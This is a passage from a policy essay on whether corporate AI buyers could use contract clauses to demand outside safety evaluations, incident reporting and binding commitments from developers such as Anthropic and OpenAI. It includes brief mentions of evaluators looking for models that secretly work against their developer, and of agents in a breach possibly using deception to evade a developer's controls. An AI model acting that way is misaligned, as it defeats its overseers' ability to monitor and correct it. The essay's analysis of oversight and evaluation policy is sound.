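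OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models could secretly work against OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

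| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November agreements | Illinois audit from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed separately with each evaluator | Materials reasonably needed for the audit |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, but narrow redactions | Varies, with limits on some findings | Summary and redacted report |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Selected training, tests and safeguards | Compliance with the law and the developer's own policy |

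thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but argued that it fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

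The sample clause would therefore require much more from OpenAI than from Anthropic. At Anthropic, it would mainly stop the company from withdrawing access before mid-2030. At OpenAI, it would extend outside evaluation to more models and give evaluators more freedom to publish. If a coalition counted both signatures equally, it would be making the same mistake as counting a new solar farm and an old reactor as equal contributions.

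The provision on private interviews may matter most. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, although they can ask it to approve more people. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, staff may now be more reluctant to speak without written protection.

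The law provides another baseline. Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York don't require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If a three-year contract starting in July 2027 demanded only the Illinois audit, it would go beyond the law for six months and duplicate the Illinois requirement for the remaining 30.

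The sample clause would still add something after 2028, because its outside evaluator would examine the models themselves, while the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own rules. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer writes its own safety framework and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

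The incident-reporting rules leave a similar gap. The Senate's text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, but exempts the report from freedom-of-information requests. It also defines such incidents narrowly. The Hugging Face breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would have qualified as a catastrophe only if it had caused more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, it might have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agents had used deception to evade OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A contract clause requiring developers to tell customers about any break-in by their models would cover cases that the law doesn't.

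Future laws could make the buyers' demand for outside testing redundant. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control over AI systems. If governments adopt his proposal, the coalition should stop claiming credit for tests that the law requires. RE100 sets a poor precedent by letting members count purchases they make to meet a government quota.

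The start date helps outsiders judge whether the clause came before the developer's decision. If a developer announces a new evaluation programme in March and customers add it to their contracts in June, the contract clause can't have caused the announcement. The customers could still have influenced it through earlier negotiations, so a coalition should publish its demands before those negotiations begin. RE100 uses a similar idea when it gives special treatment to a power plant's original buyer.

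An end date makes the coalition reconsider its demands as evaluation methods improve. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that developers' early safety commitments should resemble the first version of a product, which the company tries out and then improves. A ten-year clause naming today's tests could force developers to keep using them after researchers have found better ones. A three-year clause is less risky, but buyers should fund evaluators for longer than they fix the details of any test. They could pledge money for five years and let an independent panel update the list of tests every year.

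A clause also needs a remedy the customer can use. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so private companies can't sue under it, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Senate's text limits the penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the sample clause, a single customer paying $10 million a year could recover $2 million. The evaluator's right to report what it couldn't examine would help the customer prove a breach, because the customer might otherwise never learn that the developer had refused access.

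### Putting a promise into a contract

Some of these demands would only turn a developer's existing promise into a contractual duty. That can still be useful, because developers have changed their voluntary promises. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed not to train more capable models without proven safety measures. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that commitment with published safety plans and risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

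Anthropic had also changed the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define the protections for its next risk level before it reached the current one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 without setting out the detailed warning signs it had promised for the next level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did set capability thresholds for that level.

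A contract would make it harder for a developer to drop a pledge. If several hundred customers had written the pause pledge into their contracts in 2025, Anthropic would have had to persuade them to waive it, compensate them or let them leave. The contracts would have made no difference while Anthropic intended to keep its promise, but they would have begun to matter in February 2026. Meta's contract for power from the Clinton nuclear reactor has a similarly delayed effect.

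The effect of a contract depends on how likely the developer was to keep its word without one. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of continuing an evaluation programme voluntarily, and a contract raises that to 90%. The coalition should get credit for the 30-percentage-point increase, even though the programme already existed, but not for the whole programme. These percentages are invented, and nobody could observe them for a real developer. Still, developers' repeated changes to past promises are a good reason to think that the chance of voluntary continuation is well below 100%.

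Anthropic might never have accepted a binding pause. It dropped its pledge because it expected rivals to continue developing AI, and a contract with Anthropic's customers wouldn't stop them. Experts cited by Nolan made the same point when more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Developers should find it easier to accept giving an evaluator access, because that doesn't give rivals the same advantage as stopping development.

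Making promises binding could also lead developers to promise less. Karnofsky noted that companies often describe their safety commitments as early or exploratory, which makes them easier to publish and revise. If customers copied every published commitment into their contracts, developers' lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. A coalition could reduce this risk by asking for a few specific duties and leaving developers free to experiment in the rest of their policies.

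### Safety has no megawatt-hour

RE100 can calculate a member's progress because a megawatt-hour is the same amount of electricity in Texas and in Germany. AI safety has no such unit, so ten evaluations aren't necessarily twice as good as five, and a company can't meaningfully promise to buy "100% safe AI" by 2030. The objection is that without one, a coalition can't set a common target, compare suppliers or know whether it has succeeded.

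The limits of current AI evaluations strengthen this objection. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel adds that results vary more when evaluators test several models acting together than when they test one. The Hugging Face breach involved many agents working together, so evaluations are probably least reliable for the kind of system that caused it.

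Buyers can still verify specific acts. They can check whether an evaluator got access by the agreed date, whether the developer blocked any findings and whether it reported an incident on time. METR (2026) publicly reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Although nobody can measure how much safety that review produced, buyers can confirm that METR carried it out and published an unfavourable result.

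This reply defends the idea of safety conditions, but not a percentage target like RE100's. A developer could still complete every required act without reducing any risk. For example, it might give an evaluator access on time, then release the model unchanged after the evaluator publishes a careful warning. Electricity buyers have a similar problem even though they have a precise unit, because counting megawatt-hours doesn't establish additionality.

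A coalition could publish what each evaluator examined, what the developer withheld from the evaluator and what the developer changed afterwards. It should not reduce that record to a score, because a developer that fixed nine minor faults but ignored one serious warning could still score 90%.

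## Would AI buyers have enough leverage to get it?

A developer can refuse even a well-drafted clause, so buyers have to make refusing more expensive than agreeing. A few hundred companies could probably do that for outside evaluations and incident reports, which cost a large developer little. They would struggle to make a developer hold back a new model while its competitors released theirs. A law could force a developer to wait, but the US government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement.

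### Why AI developers need their buyers less

Renewable developers often needed a long contract to get a good loan, and buyers could sometimes save money by signing one because new plants were getting cheaper. Both sides could gain even if neither cared about the climate.

A large AI developer depends much less on any one group of customers. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the share price Anthropic (2026) announced for its stock-market listing in November, it raised roughly another $105 billion, including a private share sale. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic would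 replace $2 billion of lost yearly business in about six days.

AI customers also have more to lose by holding out. A retail chain can put off buying renewable-energy certificates and carry on as before, but a software company that gives up the best coding model for a year may fall behind competitors that keep using it. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that Ramp, a corporate-card company, could assign to a department, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

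Many AI customers don't want long contracts either, although these were the best thing electricity buyers could offer. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Fireblocks chief financial officer Michael Levine said "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because another developer could suddenly overtake the rest.

### Why developers still compete for customers

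Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks customers are in the stronger position in contract talks. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, he says companies that have signed or seen these contracts describe them as fairly loose, and that developers offer discounts to customers who commit to higher spending. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic also warned investors that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026).

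Many companies already have a second supplier. In October 2026, 44.8% of American businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 28.6 percentage points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the businesses paid both developers, or half of those that bought AI. The average price per million tokens, the small pieces of text that developers bill for, also fell by 21% in a month.

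Surveys of larger companies rank the sellers differently. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic 32% of enterprise use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A later survey by another investment firm, a16z's *leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise ai arms race*, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending and found that 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production. It covered only 100 chief information officers, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. These sources measure different things (use, spending and numbers of customers), so we can't tell from them who leads. But all of them show at least two large sellers, so a buyer has an alternative.

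Changing models still takes work. In an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of those swaps took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% took almost no effort. Some companies may have just moved to a newer model from the same developer, so the 47% doesn't measure how many would leave a supplier.

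Suppose a coalition member has 20 AI applications, and moving each one takes two engineers a month at $20,000 each. Moving them all would cost $800,000. If 400 members did this, they would spend $320 million in total, and some would probably decide that the safety condition wasn't worth it.

Buyers sometimes consider safety when they switch models. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for switching, slightly more than the 44% that named price. But most were probably thinking of their own data and products, which is a much narrower concern than whether a developer could lose control of its internal models.

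Evidence about demand is mixed too. Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October, while Anthropic's run rate rose by 14%. Ramp tracks American businesses that pay through its platform, so it probably misses much of what Anthropic sells abroad or through cloud companies. If Anthropic's growth comes mainly from those customers, a coalition of ordinary American companies has less leverage than Ramp's figures suggest.

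### What a refusal would cost

Take an illustrative coalition of 400 companies that each spend $5 million a year with a developer of Anthropic's size. Together they spend $2 billion, or about 2.5% of an $81 billion run rate, a slightly larger share than RE100's 2% of the world's electricity. Suppose the developer keeps half of this revenue after the cost of providing the service, and there is a 20% chance that the members will leave for a year if it refuses their condition. Its expected loss is

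$2 billion × 50% × 20% = $200 million

A developer that cared only about money would therefore accept a $100 million audit programme, even if the chance of the members leaving were just over 10%. That sum would pay for 200 evaluators at $500,000 each, whereas METR has six people working inside Anthropic. A realistic programme could cost far less, but a developer may worry more about leaks and embarrassing findings than about salaries.

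The coalition would have far too little leverage to make the developer stop all sales for a month. The developer would lose $6.75 billion in revenue, or about $3.4 billion after subtracting the cost of service. If it refused, it would lose only $1 billion, even if every member were certain to leave for a year.

But delaying a new model loses less revenue than stopping all sales, because customers can keep using the old one. If the new model would add $10 billion a year in revenue, a month's delay would cost about $830 million, or $420 million after subtracting the cost of service. To justify that delay, the chance of members leaving would have to be about 42%. This assumes that no rival releases a better model in the meantime and permanently takes customers. That risk is a developer's main reason to refuse.

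The $200 million figure is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $200 million |
| Only a 5% chance that members leave | $50 million |
| The developer sells 80% of the freed capacity to others | $40 million |
| The freed capacity stands idle and still has to be paid for | $400 million |
| Members spend $10 billion a year | $1 billion |
| Members' spending doubles each year, and the developer loses three years of it | $1.4 billion |

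In the short run, computing capacity matters most to buyers' leverage, which would be much greater in a slump than in a shortage. When other customers are waiting for capacity, the developer can quickly replace members who leave. If the developer has booked too much capacity, it loses their revenue and saves almost nothing. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to thezvi.

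The last row of the table may also be realistic, because customers' spending has been growing quickly. Customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending roughly $900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That growth can't continue for long, but a developer that lost a fast-growing customer would lose more than this year's sales.

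None of the inputs to this calculation is audited. The 50% margin comes from internal projections that reached the press before the listing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A run rate isn't the same as reported annual revenue, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* notes. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, but companies don't usually have part-year results audited. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion.

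OpenAI may have more reason to listen to a coalition. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker, it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. $2 billion would be almost 6% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2026. Its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion comes from audited accounts that journalists obtained but OpenAI hasn't filed publicly, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Committed customers might help OpenAI persuade investors before the stock-market listing it now plans for 2027, but its losses will also make it reluctant to delay anything it can sell.

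### A smaller push, or a better offer

Buyers don't have to cover the whole cost of a condition if the developer already sees some benefit in it. If an audit programme costs $100 million and the developer expects it to prevent $80 million in damage from incidents, the coalition only has to make up the other $20 million. A 2% chance of losing the members' business would be enough to do that. The wind project that was 50 cents short of being profitable also needed only a small additional incentive.

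Developers sometimes accept delays for their own reasons. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A coalition's threat could matter most when managers disagree about a decision like this, because it would give those who favour caution a commercial argument.

Members could also offer a spending commitment instead of threatening to leave. Anthropic's computing commitments total about $900 billion, so like a solar developer, it has large fixed costs and uncertain future sales. A promise to spend $2 billion a year for two years would reduce some of that risk. If such a promise normally earned a 5% discount, members could ask for a $100 million evaluation programme instead. Two years is short enough to answer part of Levine's objection, and the contract could let members leave early if the AI developer broke the safety clause.

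This would be a fairly cheap way to pay for evaluations, but only members would pay, while other customers would keep their discounts and still benefit. If members left, the developer could also sell the freed capacity to less careful companies.

### The largest buyers also sell AI

A few customers have far more leverage than the 400 companies in the example. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, although none contributed more than 10%. Only about 250 customers had spent $10 million or more over the previous year.

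Spending on the two main developers is just as uneven. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. A coalition of retailers, food companies and manufacturers like those in RE100 would leave out most of this spending.

Anthropic hasn't named its largest customers. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) guesses that the top two in 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, they would be difficult coalition members, because a coding tool without the latest models could quickly lose its own customers. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, has other interests in how AI developers behave.

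Cloud companies have the most complicated position. Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through cloud marketplaces, which sell its models alongside computing and storage. The cloud companies couldn't withhold this money, because their customers spend it, but they could decide which models to promote and on what terms.

A strict safety condition would affect Amazon or Google in several ways:

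| The cloud company's role | Likely effect of a strict condition on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Reseller | Lower fees if sales stop |
| Investor | A less valuable stake if growth slows |
| Supplier of computing power | Little at first, because Anthropic has already promised to pay |
| Rival developer | A slower competitor, or similar demands on its own models |
| Customer | A safer product |

The fees alone give cloud companies a strong reason to keep sales going. Business Standard reports that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic sales they handled in 2025. If that rate and the 48% share still applied, an $81 billion run rate would bring them about $6 billion a year.

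The same companies compete with Anthropic, so they might support conditions that are harder for Anthropic to meet than for themselves. Google, for example, could favour a test that its own Gemini models already pass. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the biggest buyers of clean energy, but in that market they mostly act as customers. In AI, it's hard to tell whether they want a condition because it reduces risk or because it helps their business.

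Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic don't give them much control over it either. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The two companies' shares have no voting rights, so they couldn't vote to make Anthropic slow down, and they could lose money if it did.

RE100 excludes companies that earn most of their revenue from selling power. A similar rule for companies that sell AI would still admit Google, which earns most of its revenue elsewhere. A coalition could let cloud companies sign its clause but not vote on what the clause requires. It could also ask them to apply the condition to every frontier model in their marketplaces, including their own. This would cover far more sales than the coalition's $2 billion, and buyers could see from any refusal how much a cloud company's other interests mattered.

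Competition law also poses a risk, because rivals that jointly refuse to buy from a developer could be accused of an illegal group boycott. Singh raises this concern about Anthropic's Project Glasswing. To reduce this risk, a coalition could let each member decide for itself whether to buy, and ask the US Justice Department for its view in advance.

### Would a law achieve more?

RE100's clearest policy success was in the rules for Chinese certificates. AI buyers may have even better reasons to lobby. A law can cover developers that sell nothing to the coalition, and it can apply to models used only inside a company. It can also require every developer to delay a dangerous model, so that none of them loses customers to a competitor that didn't wait. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

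As an illustration, a coalition might get one developer to spend $100 million a year on evaluation for three years, or $300 million in total. A law that made five developers do the same for ten years would produce $5 billion of evaluation. Lobbying for the law would be the better choice if it raised the chance of passage by more than 6 percentage points, even if the contract were certain to succeed. Spending is a poor measure of safety, but the example shows how much a law gains by covering more developers and lasting longer.

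Six points may be realistic for a state bill that already has some support, particularly if large local employers speak up for it, but it would be a lot to expect in Congress. Buyers can also pursue both contracts and legislation, since a clause that has already worked gives lawmakers something more specific to copy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The one-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, although the government may later turn it into law, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super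 Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The accord makes it harder for these companies to argue that outside evaluation is unreasonable in principle. But it doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will work out standards at regular meetings among themselves. Two companies could both claim to follow the accord even if one gave its evaluator free access for a year and the other allowed a week with selected documents.

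Buyers could ask lawmakers to close that gap with minimum rules on an evaluator's independence, access and freedom to publish. They could also ask lawmakers to require developers to tell customers about serious incidents, and to let customers end a contract without penalty when a developer breaks the rules. Other states could copy the yearly audits that Illinois will require, but set the standards themselves instead of leaving them to each developer.

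Banks, hospitals and power companies could also use a federal consultation to explain what they need to know about the AI models they buy. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. It will consult AI companies, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). However, the administration has shown little interest in compulsory rules. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

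A buyers' scheme could make this worse. If several hundred well-known companies announced that they bought only from developers with outside evaluators, officials could argue that the market had solved the problem, and developers could cite the scheme when opposing a stricter law. The argument would be weak, because contracts don't bind developers that sell to other customers, but it could persuade a legislator who already wanted to avoid regulation.

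To reduce this risk, the coalition could publicly support a law from the start and require members not to lobby against one. Unlike RE100's ban on fossil-fuel lobbying, this rule should also cover members' trade associations, at least by making members disclose what those associations lobby for. The coalition could also have the safety clause in each contract expire when an equivalent law takes effect, so that developers can't present the clause as a permanent substitute for a law.
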